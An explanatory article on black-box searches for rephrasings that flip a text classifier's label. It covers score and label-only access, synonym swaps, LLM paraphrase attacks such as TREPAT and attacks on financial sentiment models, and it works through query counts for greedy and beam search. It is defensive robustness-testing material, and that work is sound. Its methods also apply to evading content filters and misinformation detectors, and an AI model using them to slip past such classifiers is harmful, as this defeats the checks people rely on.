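# Black-box search for rephrasings that change a text classifier's decision

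## What a search near a decision boundary looks for

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025) gives examples such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, whether a chatbot is giving financial advice and whether a website spreads medical misinformation. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of labelled test texts it classifies correctly.

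Accuracy on a fixed set of texts doesn't measure how a classifier handles other wordings of the same opinions, because each opinion in the set appears in only one wording. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, add that developers usually gather test texts in the same way as training texts, so they overestimate how well the model will perform elsewhere. To test other wordings, a search program takes a text that the classifier labels correctly, rewords it, submits the new version and repeats until the label changes or a stopping rule ends the run. Researchers call this procedure an adversarial attack, even when the person running it owns the classifier, and they call a successful rewording an adversarial example. The classifier being tested is the target classifier, often called the "victim model".

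### Scores, the boundary and the margin

Most classifiers compute a score for every label and output the label with the highest score. In an invented example, a two-label sentiment classifier gives the review "A gentle film, carried by a perfect lead performance" a probability of 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative", so it outputs "positive".

The decision boundary separates inputs that receive one label from inputs that receive another. With two labels, it lies where both probabilities equal 0.50. The score margin is the current label's score minus the next-highest score, so scores of 0.90 and 0.10 give a margin of 0.80. At the boundary, the margin is zero. A flip is a change in the predicted label caused by rewording the text.

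Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, shows how a flip can happen. In a basic version, each word has a weight, which the program learns from training texts. The program adds up the weights and a constant to get a total z, then turns z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90, and a total of 0 gives 0.50. Suppose that "perfect" has a weight of +1.8, while "flawless", which happened to occur mostly in sarcastic reviews in the training set, has a weight of −0.6. Replacing "perfect" with "flawless" lowers the total by 2.4, from 2.2 to −0.2. The probability of "positive" drops to 0.45 and the label becomes "negative", though the reviewer's opinion is the same as before. Neural networks don't give each word one fixed weight, but they also learn from patterns of words that track meaning imperfectly.

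A text with a wide margin can still be one word away from the boundary. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a software library for these searches, gives a real example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model of the time, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the label to negative with 100% confidence. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that a significant portion of the adversarial examples from existing methods change only one word.

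### Why a flip counts as an error

A sentiment label is supposed to depend on the opinion in the review, so two wordings of the same opinion have the same correct label. A classifier that outputs "positive" for one and "negative" for the other is wrong at least once, even if nobody knows which output is wrong. Researchers normally start from texts that the classifier labels correctly, so the mistake must be in its label for the rewording. Ribeiro and colleagues call any pair of texts a bug if the two mean the same thing but the classifier's outputs for them differ.

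"Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models" describes a search for replacement rules that flip many predictions at once. Some of the rules that worked on a small sentiment model trained on film reviews swap very ordinary words. Changing "movie" to "film" flipped 2% of the model's previously correct predictions, and changing "is" to "was" flipped 4%. Changing "Excellent film" to "Excellent movie" flipped the prediction from positive to negative.

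But this argument depends on the task. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep the meaning, but it changes the correct label, so a flip would not be an error. For sentiment, or for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), it is much safer to assume that a rewording with the same meaning has the same correct label. The rewording must still keep the meaning, and automatic tests of meaning make mistakes, so a flip is only a suspected error until someone has read it.

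### What the search receives from the classifier

A query is one candidate, meaning one reworded text, submitted to the target classifier. What comes back determines how the search can proceed.

With score access, the search receives the probability or score of each label. Suppose it changes "film" to "movie" in the review above and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.86. The label hasn't changed, but the drop is evidence that the edit moved the text towards the boundary, so the search can keep the edit and build on it. With label-only access, the same query returns only "positive". The search can't distinguish an edit that got halfway to the boundary from one that did nothing, so it needs different methods.

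Both kinds of access are narrower than access to the model's internals. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Someone with the model's parameters can calculate how the output responds to a small change in the input, while someone running a black-box search has to find this out by trying changes.

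The vocabulary is untidy. Score access also goes by "soft-label" or "score-based", and label-only access by "hard-label" or "decision-based". "Grey-box" is worse, because it has two meanings:

- Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, use it for access to predictions and probabilities, which is plain score access. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, work with the same access and call it black-box, while noting that some people say "greybox".
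- NIST uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge of the internals, as when an attacker knows the architecture of the model but not its parameters.

Anyone judging a test should ignore the colour and find out whether the search received scores.

The realistic kind of access depends on who is searching. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) state in *LBA* that most real-world APIs (the interfaces through which outside programs call a model) return no confidence scores, so they consider label-only attacks more practical. A developer testing a classifier in-house can usually read the scores and has little reason to ignore them except to imitate an outsider. Guo and colleagues also point out that queries cost an outsider money and that many similar inputs may expose the attack. They therefore include a query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed for one original text, in their definition of the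 problem.

### The four parts of a search

In *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues split every attack into a goal, a set of permitted edits (which they call a "transformation"), a set of constraints and a search method. This breakdown is useful for reading test reports, because two attacks with different names often share most of their parts. The TextAttack library includes versions of two well-known attacks on classifiers, TextFooler (2019) and the genetic attack (2018).

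| Part | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Permitted edits | Swap a word for a near-synonym | Swap a word for a near-synonym |
| Constraints | Similarity of the swapped words, same part of speech, similarity of the whole sentences | Similarity of the swapped words, a limit on the share of words changed, a check by a language model that the text reads plausibly |
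| Search method | Greedy, starting with the most influential words | Genetic algorithm |

The goal is a yes-or-no test on the classifier's output. Any wrong label passes the test if the goal is untargeted, but only a particular one does if it is targeted. The two goals are the same for a classifier with two labels because only one label is wrong.

The permitted edits say what the program may do to the text, and the constraints are automatic tests that each candidate must pass. A constraint may concern meaning or grammar, or how many characters differ from the original. It may also concern whether a reader would suspect tampering. Together, the edits and constraints fix the search space, which Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write as

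S(x) = { T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) holds for every j }

where x is the original text, T(x) is an edited version and C_1, C_2 and so on are the constraints. Loosening a constraint enlarges S(x), and a larger space is more likely to contain a flip. A high success rate may therefore reflect lenient constraints as much as a clever search or a weak classifier.

The search method decides which candidates to submit and in what order, because there are far too many to try them all. Yoo and colleagues count (T + 1)^W − 1 edited versions of a text with W words and T possible substitutes for each word, before the constraints remove any. A ten-word text with five substitutes per word has 60,466,175 such versions.

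To choose among candidates that haven't flipped the label, a search with score access needs a number to push upwards. The usual objective, and the one Yoo and colleagues use, is

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

where x′ is the candidate, y is the correct label of the original text and F_y(x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to y. The original review scores 0.10. The version with "movie" scores 0.14, and the version with "flawless" scores 0.55, which is past the boundary.

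With two labels, raising this objective is equivalent to shrinking the margin, because the objective is 1 − p and the margin before a flip is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct label. With three labels, as in entailment tasks, a candidate can have a higher objective and still have a larger margin. Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.45 for the correct label and 0.44 and 0.11 for the other two, and another has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The second has the higher objective (0.60 against 0.55), but the first is closer to a flip in score, with a margin of 0.01 against 0.10. Fazla and colleagues handle this by favouring edits that both lower the probability of the original label and raise that of the target label.

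### Two ways to report success

Suppose a developer has 100 labelled texts. The classifier gets 90 of them right, and the search, run on those 90, flips 45.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the search finds a flip: 45 out of 90, or 50%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all the texts that the classifier still gets right once every successful rewording has replaced its original: 45 out of 100, or 45%. The 10 texts that it got wrong from the start count against accuracy under attack and play no part in the success rate. Belde and colleagues give a formula that links the two measures:

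attack success rate = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

With the numbers above, that is (90 − 45) / 90, which is 50% again.

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a second classifier gets 60 of the 100 texts right, and the search flips 24 of those. Its attack success rate is 40%, which looks better than the first classifier's 50%, but its accuracy under attack is 36%, which is worse than the first classifier's 45%. The second classifier keeps a larger share of its correct decisions, but it had fewer to begin with. A report that gives one of the two figures should also give the original accuracy, so that readers can calculate the other.

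### Why developers run these searches

The simplest reason to run such a search is to find errors that the test set doesn't contain. From a list of flips, a developer can see which harmless changes the classifier mishandles. A pattern such as flips caused by swapping "film" and "movie" is specific enough to fix.

A second use is comparing models. Belde and colleagues ran the same search, with synonym swaps and score access, on samples of 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. On IMDB film reviews, a standard greedy version succeeded against 99% of the texts for DistilBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and 98% for Llama 3, a much larger language model, so size alone evidently gave little protection. The success rate was 70% for DeBERTa, another BERT-style model, and 99% for T5. On Yelp reviews the order reversed, with 95% for DeBERTa and 74% for T5. Because the ranking can change with the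 texts, a developer choosing between models should run the comparison on texts like their own.

Developers can also label each flip correctly, add it to the training set and retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 16 replacement rules that human judges had accepted as harmless. The rules flipped 12.6% of the sentiment model's correct predictions before retraining and 3.4% afterwards, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy. The test used the same rules as the retraining, so it shows that the model unlearned known faults but gives little evidence about unknown ones. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) report a broader benefit in the journal version of *Single Word Change Is All You Need*. Their defence cut the success rate of their own one-word attack by 30.4% on one classifier and 21.2% on another, and also lowered the success of existing attacks that change several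 words.

The repair can make a classifier less accurate on ordinary sentences. In *TextAttack*, Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM, a small neural network of an older type, on 3,000 sentences from film reviews. Its accuracy was 77.30% on the original sentences and 2.23% under attack by TextFooler. After they trained it on TextFooler's flips, accuracy under that attack rose to 29.63%, but accuracy on the original sentences fell to 61.85%. By the formula above, the attack success rate dropped from 97% to 52%, even though the model now got many more ordinary sentences wrong. NIST says this kind of training usually causes some loss of accuracy on unaltered data.

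## Generating candidate rephrasings

A search can find a rephrasing that changes the classifier's decision only if its permitted edits can produce that rephrasing. Most of the searches described so far swap single words, so they need a list of replacements for each word. Yoo and colleagues took their lists from word embeddings, WordNet and HowNet. Masked language models are another source, and some newer attacks rewrite whole sentences instead of using lists.

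### Where replacement words come from

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program learns the vectors from a large body of text, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To replace a word, the search takes the words whose vectors have the highest cosines with that word's vector.

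Words with different meanings can occur in similar contexts, so an embedding can place opposites like "cheap" and "expensive", or members of the same category like "Monday" and "Tuesday", close together. Yoo and colleagues used a counter-fitted version of GloVe, a well-known set of English embeddings. Counter-fitting pulls listed synonyms together and pushes listed antonyms apart, but it does little for pairs like "Monday" and "Tuesday", which are neither.

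WordNet is a hand-compiled database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Antonyms are therefore rarely a problem, but the substitute has to match the sense used in the text, and a simple search pools synonyms from every sense. It can turn "The film has a clever plot" into "The film has a clever patch", because "patch" is a synonym for "plot" in the sense of a piece of ground.

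HowNet, also compiled by hand, describes each sense of a word with a few basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they have the same sememes. This gives more candidates than strict synonymy because the descriptions are coarse. If the only sememe for both "apple" and "pear" is "fruit", the search can swap them. That may be harmless in a restaurant review, but it can change the correct label in an entailment task, because "A man is eating an apple" doesn't imply "A man is eating a pear".

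A masked language model, such as BERT, learns by filling gaps in ordinary text. The search hides one word and takes the model's most probable fillers as replacements. Unlike the entries in a fixed list, the fillers depend on the rest of the sentence, so they usually fit its grammar and topic. But the model has no access to the hidden word, and an antonym often fits the gap as well as a synonym. In "The acting was good", both "great" and "bad" can replace "good". If the search submits "The acting was bad" and the label changes to "negative", the classifier is right, but the search wrongly records a success.

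Masked models are useful in languages that lack large lexical databases. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) used one to attack sentiment classifiers for Bangla. In one example, a comment says, roughly, that someone has said exactly the right thing, and the classifier labelled it positive with 53% confidence. That confidence was low enough that replacing one masked word with either of two fillers changed the label to neutral, with 52% and 47% confidence.

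### How many candidates there are

In the formula given earlier, (T + 1)^W − 1, each of the W words has T + 1 options because the search can replace it in T ways or leave it alone. Subtracting 1 excludes the original sentence. A 12-word sentence with five replacements per word has 6^12 − 1 = 2,176,782,335 candidates. At 1,000 candidates a second, trying them all would take about 25 days, and adding a thirteenth word would multiply that time by about six.

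Real words don't all have the same number of replacements. If the first word has T_1, the second T_2 and so on, the count becomes

(T_1 + 1)(T_2 + 1) … (T_W + 1) − 1

A word with no acceptable replacement, as "the" often is, contributes a factor of 1. Many attacks also limit how many words may change. If the limit is m words and each word has T replacements, the count is

C(W, 1) T + C(W, 2) T^2 + … + C(W, m) T^m

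where C(W, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of W. The table applies these formulas to the 12-word sentence.

| Permitted edits | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Five replacements for every word | 2,176,782,335 |
| Two replacements for every word | 531,440 |
| Five replacements for five of the words, none for the rest | 7,775 |
| Five replacements for every word, at most two words changed | 1,710 |
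| Five replacements for every word, at most one word changed | 60 |

### What the constraints remove

A part-of-speech constraint rejects any replacement that belongs to a different word class from the original, such as a verb in place of the noun "plot". It has no threshold to adjust, and it misses all four typical errors above, since "patch" is a noun like "plot" and "bad" is an adjective like "good".

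Word similarity has a threshold, usually a minimum cosine between the vectors of the old word and the new one. Raising the minimum shortens the list of replacements at each position, and the effect multiplies across the sentence. If each word can also stay unchanged, going from five replacements per word to two cuts the number of candidate rephrasings of a 12-word sentence by a factor of about 4,096.

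A sentence similarity constraint compares the whole candidate with the original. Typically, an encoder (a model that turns a text into a vector) processes both texts, and the cosine between their vectors must reach a set minimum. Ahmed and colleagues used the encoder LaBSE with a minimum of 0.7. Yoo and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder with WordNet, but used BERTScore with HowNet and the embeddings. BERTScore matches the words of the two texts using vectors that depend on context.

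Raising the minimum sentence similarity tends to remove heavily edited candidates first. Two swaps that each pass alone may fail together, so shortening the word lists in advance can't enforce this constraint. The same threshold is also likely to be more lenient for long texts, because one odd word hardly moves the vector for a 600-word article but may move the vector for a five-word sentence a long way.

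Raising the limit on edits, by contrast, enlarges the search space. Ahmed and colleagues limited their word-swapping attack to changing at most 20% of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token is a word, a 12-word sentence can have at most two changes, which reduces the number of candidates from more than two billion to 1,710.

Tightening a constraint can remove rephrasings that change the classifier's decision while preserving the text's meaning, along with those that change the meaning. Requiring a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved, because the models that measure similarity learn from patterns of words and may give "The acting was good" and "The acting was bad" a high score.

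The source of replacement words and the constraints together can matter more than the search method. Against a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues' greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of texts with word embeddings as the source and 93.2% with HowNet. Only the embedding version set a minimum word similarity, so the difference can't be attributed to HowNet's word lists alone.

### Rewriting whole sentences

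Swapping words one for one can't change a sentence's structure, for example by moving a date to the front or replacing three words with two. Ahmed and colleagues also tried two ways of changing the structure. In one, a model trained to paraphrase Bangla rewrote the sentence. In the other, which they call back-translation, one model translated the sentence into English and another translated it back.

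The paraphraser and the translator each submit a single rewriting of each text, and the attempt fails if the label stays the same. In the *destroR* benchmark, word-swapping attacks from the English literature were more successful. One of them, BAE, which fills gaps with a masked model, reached an attack success rate of 54.2%. But BAE could try many candidates for each text, so this result doesn't show that rewriting is a weak kind of edit.

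A language model can supply many rewritings of the same sentence. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, describe TREPAT, a program that uses a language model in this way and then breaks the rewritings into smaller edits. Its target classifiers judge the credibility of English texts, such as single sentences that may be propaganda, claims paired with evidence, Twitter threads and news articles. Przybyła and colleagues criticised the word-swapping attacks that did best on these tasks because they could need thousands of queries for one text and, according to human judges, often changed the meaning of the surrounding phrase.

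#### Splitting and rephrasing

TREPAT first splits the text into fragments, because language models, especially small ones, often left out important parts when they rephrased long sentences. It separates a claim from its evidence if the input contains both, then splits at line breaks and between sentences. It also splits at dashes, quotation marks, commas and colons if the resulting pieces are at least 60 characters long. Przybyła and colleagues chose this minimum because shorter fragments gave the model too little context and lost their meaning. The program records where each fragment came from so that it can later combine edits from different parts of the text.

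It then sends each fragment to a language model with one of six prompts:

- "Rephrase" is the basic request.
- "Paraphrase" aims to keep the meaning more strictly.
- "Simplify" asks for a simpler equivalent.
- "Formal" asks for a more formal style.
- "Informal" asks for a less formal style.
- "Change" tells the model to make changes and only to try to preserve the meaning. In early trials it produced more aggressive edits.

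The prompts describe the kind of text wanted without specifying how many edits to make. PromptAttack, an earlier method, gives instructions such as replacing at most two words. It also uses the model under attack to write the rewordings, which is impossible if that model is a content filter that can't generate text.

Przybyła and colleagues compared six small language models, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters: three versions of Llama, two of Gemma and one of OLMo. They first gave every model the "rephrase" prompt for 400 texts from each of the four tasks. They then gave all six prompts to the model chosen from those results.

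Both stages used the BODEGA score, which multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the label changed, similarity of meaning and similarity of characters. A candidate that flips the label with a meaning score of 0.8 and a character score of 0.9 gets 0.72, and one that doesn't flip it gets 0. Because it includes character similarity, the score favours prompts and models that flip the label with light edits. Someone testing a classifier on heavily reworded texts might rank the prompts and models differently.

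The two stages cover 11 of the 36 possible pairings of model and prompt. A model that does poorly with "rephrase" but well with "simplify" would drop out before it was tested with "simplify". The prompts may also favour Gemma models, since Przybyła and colleagues developed the wording by experimenting with an earlier version of Gemma.

#### Breaking a rephrasing into changes

In one of Przybyła and colleagues' examples, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease."

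To find out what changed, TREPAT uses the Wagner–Fischer algorithm. This calculates the edit distance between two sequences, which is the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the rephrasing. Each value is the smallest of three options:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

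The program can delete word i of the original, add word j of the rephrasing, or match the two words. A match adds c edits, where c is 0 if the words are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other. The starting values are D(i, 0) = i, since turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, and D(0, j) = j. The program fills in a table of these values and then traces back through it to recover the shortest sequence of edits.

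For the two sentences about food prices, the distance in words is six. There are five replacements and one deletion, because "is resulting in" has one word more than "has caused". TREPAT merges neighbouring edits, which leaves three changes:

- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

The first two make changes that a one-for-one word swap can't sensibly make. Replacing "rise" with "surge" but keeping "of" would give "surge of food prices", which is wrong.

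TREPAT then discards changes that consist only of additions or only of deletions, because they often come from text that the language model moved. Suppose the model rewrites "On Friday the minister resigned" as "The minister resigned on Friday". The comparison shows a deletion at the start and an addition at the end, and applying only one of them would either remove the day or repeat it. TREPAT also discards any change that affects more than two thirds of its fragment or more than one third of the whole text.

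#### Recombining the changes

Each of the three changes can be applied or left out, so a single rephrasing gives 2^3 − 1 = 7 candidates. Three contain one change, three contain two, and one is the complete rephrasing. Further rephrasings may offer other replacements for the same phrases, and the number of candidates then grows as it does for word swaps.

TREPAT adds changes one at a time, using beam search to decide which partly edited texts to keep. It doesn't apply a change to words that an earlier change has altered. It also uses each change only in the sentence it came from, because phrases that are interchangeable there, such as "is resulting in" and "has caused", may not be interchangeable elsewhere. If the changes run out before the label flips, the language model rephrases the best candidate so far and the process starts again.

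A rephrasing that isn't split into separate edits is usually a poor candidate because it contains more edits than are needed to change the classifier's decision. Przybyła and colleagues observed this in preliminary experiments. Each unnecessary edit lowers the similarity scores and may change the meaning. In the food-price example, "surge" implies a sharper increase than "rise", and "unease" is milder than "discontent". If the classifier checks facts, replacing "rise" with "surge" could make a true claim false.

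Edits can also cancel each other out. Suppose the classifier gives the original sentence a probability of 0.70 for the correct label. The "surge" edit lowers this by 0.15, the "caused" edit raises it by 0.20 and the "unease" edit lowers it by 0.10. If the effects add up, the complete rephrasing has a probability of 0.65 and the label stays the same. With only the "surge" and "unease" edits, the probability is 0.45 and a two-label classifier changes its decision. A search that submitted only the complete rephrasing would miss this.

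### Paraphrases of financial news

Financial sentiment models label sentences from business news as positive, negative or neutral. In *Sentiment Spin*, Leippold (2023) used GPT-3 to reword such sentences and reported that context-aware methods such as BERT "remain robust". In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used a stronger language model, GPT-4o, and changed the predictions of two leading models, FinBERT (a version of BERT for financial text) and FinGPT, on a substantial proportion of sentences. Türetken and Leippold published the study under the same title in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2026.

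In a review of the 2026 article, tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the steps. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence. The attack then ranks them by a ratio of two embedding similarities, which can be written as

r(x′) = sim_G(x, x′) / sim_M(x, x′)

where x is the original, x′ is the paraphrase, sim_G is their similarity according to GPT-4o and sim_M is their similarity according to the target classifier. GPT-4o checks that a paraphrase has kept the original sentiment before the attack accepts it. The attack tests only the three best candidates for each sentence, because testing more brings negligible gains.

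The ratio is high when GPT-4o's similarity score is high relative to the other model's. A paraphrase with scores of 0.95 and 0.90 gets about 1.06, while one with 0.93 and 0.60 gets 1.55. But a loose paraphrase with 0.60 and 0.30 would rank above both at 2.00, even though GPT-4o gives it a low similarity to the original. A high ratio doesn't establish that the meaning is the same, so the separate check is essential. That check covers sentiment, and GPT-4o performs it on its own paraphrases.

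#### The access it needs

Tommijohnsen calls this a "pure black-box attack" because it uses no gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. The 2024 version of *Battle of Transformers* and an earlier thesis by Can Türetken, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), both call the method white-box. The white-box label is the safer guide for a tester because the ratio's denominator requires the target classifier's own embeddings, which a service that returns only labels or scores doesn't reveal.

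Someone with score access could use the paraphrases without the ratio by submitting them all to the classifier and seeing which ones lower the correct label's score. This would take up to 25 queries per sentence. With label-only access, the same procedure would still find any paraphrase that changes the classifier's decision.

#### The results

Both models had trained on the Financial PhraseBank, a public set of labelled sentences. According to tommijohnsen, the attack reduced FinBERT's accuracy on this set from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. By the formula given earlier, that gives attack success rates of about 27% and 21%. The reported flip rates are slightly higher, at 30% and 22%, perhaps because they also count sentences the models had mislabelled before the attack.

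On two datasets that the models hadn't trained on, FinBERT's predictions changed for 54% and 50% of the sentences, and FinGPT's changed for a little over 40%. Testing a classifier only on sentences from datasets it trained on may therefore make it look more robust than it is.

The models also failed in different ways. On both unfamiliar datasets, more than a third of FinGPT's positive predictions became neutral. Fewer than 11% became negative on any of the three datasets. FinBERT's positive predictions became negative more often, over 20% of the time on the PhraseBank. Tommijohnsen argues that the new label matters more to a trader than the overall flip rate, because a neutral label cancels a trade while a negative one reverses it. Both changes count equally as successes in an untargeted attack.

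Some of the flips depend on equivalences that a general list of synonyms would probably miss. "Narrowed" and "fell" aren't synonyms in most sentences, but they mean the same thing when they describe a loss. FinBERT changed its label from positive to negative when "fell" or "dropped" replaced "narrowed". It also labelled a forecast that sales would "fall between" two figures as negative, although "fall" doesn't mean a decline there.

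Other rephrasings changed the label by removing verbs such as "rose", so that the reader has to compare the numbers. The absence of such words can't fully explain the neutral label in tommijohnsen's opening example, "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million", which contains both "increased" and "up".

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate, 93.4%, for an attack on financial models including FinBERT. Comparing this figure with the 30% doesn't show which attack is better unless both were tested with the same constraints, texts and number of tries.

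#### More paraphrases, more flips

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) reused the paraphrase attack to study how the number of candidates affects the result. The study started with 190 PhraseBank sentences that FinBERT labelled correctly, and 185 of them had usable paraphrases, typically about 35 each. Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, measured how close each paraphrase was to its original.

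With four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence, the search found one that flipped the classifier's decision for at most about 11% of the sentences. That rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases and 39% with all of them. Under the tightest similarity limits, the search found no flips because no paraphrase was close enough to qualify. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the same paper reports a correlation over 184 sentences, supposedly those with a flip, which would be nearly the whole sample.

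Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also found that distance between embeddings can be a poor guide to flips, because a paraphrase can move a sentence's vector a long way without bringing it closer to the decision boundary. In a linear approximation based on the paraphrases, the largest movement available in any direction was typically more than five times the largest movement available towards the boundary. Sim_M, the ratio's denominator, measures movement in any direction, so it can favour paraphrases that move the vector far without changing the classifier's decision. If the search has access to the correct label's score, that score is a more direct guide.

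## Greedy search and beam search

With score access, a search can build a rewording one edit at a time and use the correct label's score to decide which edits to keep. Greedy search keeps only the best text after each step. Beam search keeps several, so an edit that was second-best at first can still become part of a rewording that changes the classifier's decision.

### The procedures

Yoo and colleagues tested versions that change each word at most once. Full greedy search works as follows:

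1. Make every permitted replacement of a single word in the current text, starting with the original.
2. Submit each resulting candidate to the classifier.
3. If a candidate flips the label, stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the candidate with the lowest score for the correct label. It becomes the current text.
5. Go back to step 1, but leave the changed words alone. If no replacements remain, the search has failed.

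This procedure looks at the whole text again after every edit. Greedy search with importance ranking saves queries by fixing the order of the words in advance:

1. Remove or mask each word of the original in turn and submit the result.
2. Rank the words by how much the correct label's score fell.
3. Take the highest-ranked word and submit a candidate for each of its replacements.
4. If a candidate flips the label, stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that gives the lowest score.
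5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next word in the ranking. If no words remain, the search has failed.

Beam search resembles full greedy search but works on several texts at once. The number of texts it keeps after each step is the beam width, k:

1. Start with the original as the only kept text.
2. Make every permitted replacement of a single word in every kept text.
3. Submit the candidates. If one flips the label, stop.
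4. Otherwise, keep the k candidates with the lowest scores for the correct label and discard the rest.
5. Go back to step 2. If no replacements remain, the search has failed.

Beam search with a width of 1 is the same as full greedy search, as Zhu, Zhao and Wu point out in *BeamAttack* (2023). Their success rate against a BERT classifier for film reviews rose gradually as they widened the beam.

### The maximum number of queries

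Suppose a sentence has W = 12 words, each word has T = 5 replacements, and every replacement passes the constraints. If the search never finds a flip, it uses the maximum number of queries. The counts below exclude the query that scores the original sentence.

Greedy search with importance ranking needs one query per word for the ranking and then one per replacement:

W + WT = 12 + 60 = 72

Full greedy search submits 12 × 5 = 60 candidates in the first round. One word has then changed, so the second round has 11 × 5 = 55, the third has 50, and so on down to 5:

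T × W(W + 1)/2 = 5 × 78 = 390

Beam search also starts with 60 candidates, because at first it has only the original to work on. From the second round onwards it does the work of full greedy search k times over. For a width of 8, the total is

WT + kT × W(W − 1)/2 = 60 + 8 × 5 × 66 = 2,700

Beam search can reach the same text by two routes, for example by changing the same two words in either order. A program that caches the results of earlier queries will therefore submit fewer than 2,700 queries.

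The differences grow with the length of the text:

| Search | Maximum for 12 words | Maximum for 120 words |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with importance ranking | 72 | 720 |
| Full greedy | 390 | 36,300 |
| Beam, width 8 | 2,700 | 286,200 |

Making the text ten times longer multiplies the number of queries by ten if the search uses a ranking and by roughly a hundred if it doesn't. In measurements by Yoo and colleagues, the number of queries likewise grew in proportion to length for the ranking methods and with the square of length for full greedy search and beam search.

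### When the best first edit leads nowhere

Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a score of 0.90, and the search can make three edits, A, B and C, each to a different word. The label flips when the score falls below 0.50.

| Edits made | Score of the correct label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.78 |
| C | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.45 |
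| A, B and C | 0.55 |

Full greedy search tries the three edits separately and keeps A. It then tries adding B or C and keeps C, which brings the score to 0.60. Adding B lowers the score to 0.55. No edits remain, so the search fails after six queries, even though B and C together would have flipped the label.

Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both A and B after the first round. In the second round it tries A with B, A with C, and B with C. B with C scores 0.45, so the search succeeds. It also needs six queries, provided it submits A with B only once.

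With importance ranking, the result depends on the order. If A comes first, the search keeps it and ends at 0.55, like full greedy search. If B and C are the top two words, the search flips the label once it has changed both. A ranking that disagrees with the scores of the individual edits can therefore, by luck, flip a label that full greedy search doesn't.

B and C lower the score by 0.12 and 0.10 on their own but by 0.45 together. This could happen in a review that praises a film twice. If the search replaces one word of praise, the other still supports the label, so the score drops sharply only after both are replaced.

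Width 2 is enough here because there are only three edits to choose from. If a fourth edit, D, had brought the score to 0.75 on its own, the beam would have kept A and D, dropped B and C, and missed the combination of B and C in the next round.

### When greedy search is nearly optimal

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which greedy search can't do much worse than the best possible search. Let f(S) be the highest score that the wrong label can reach if the search may change only the words in the set S. The task is to find the set of at most m words that maximizes f(S). Lei and colleagues showed that this is NP-hard for classifiers in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the text.

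The task becomes easier if f is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. For any set S, any larger set R that contains it, and any word i outside R,

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(R ∪ {i}) − f(R)

Letting the search change word i helps at least as much early on as it does once the search can also change other words.

A classic result about submodular functions then limits how badly greedy search can do. Suppose the best set of m words would raise f by G in total. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from those m words, measured from wherever the search now stands, must add up to at least the remaining gap. At least one of the words therefore closes 1/m of the gap, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that word. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of its original size, so the search has gained at least

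[1 − (1 − 1/m)^m] × G

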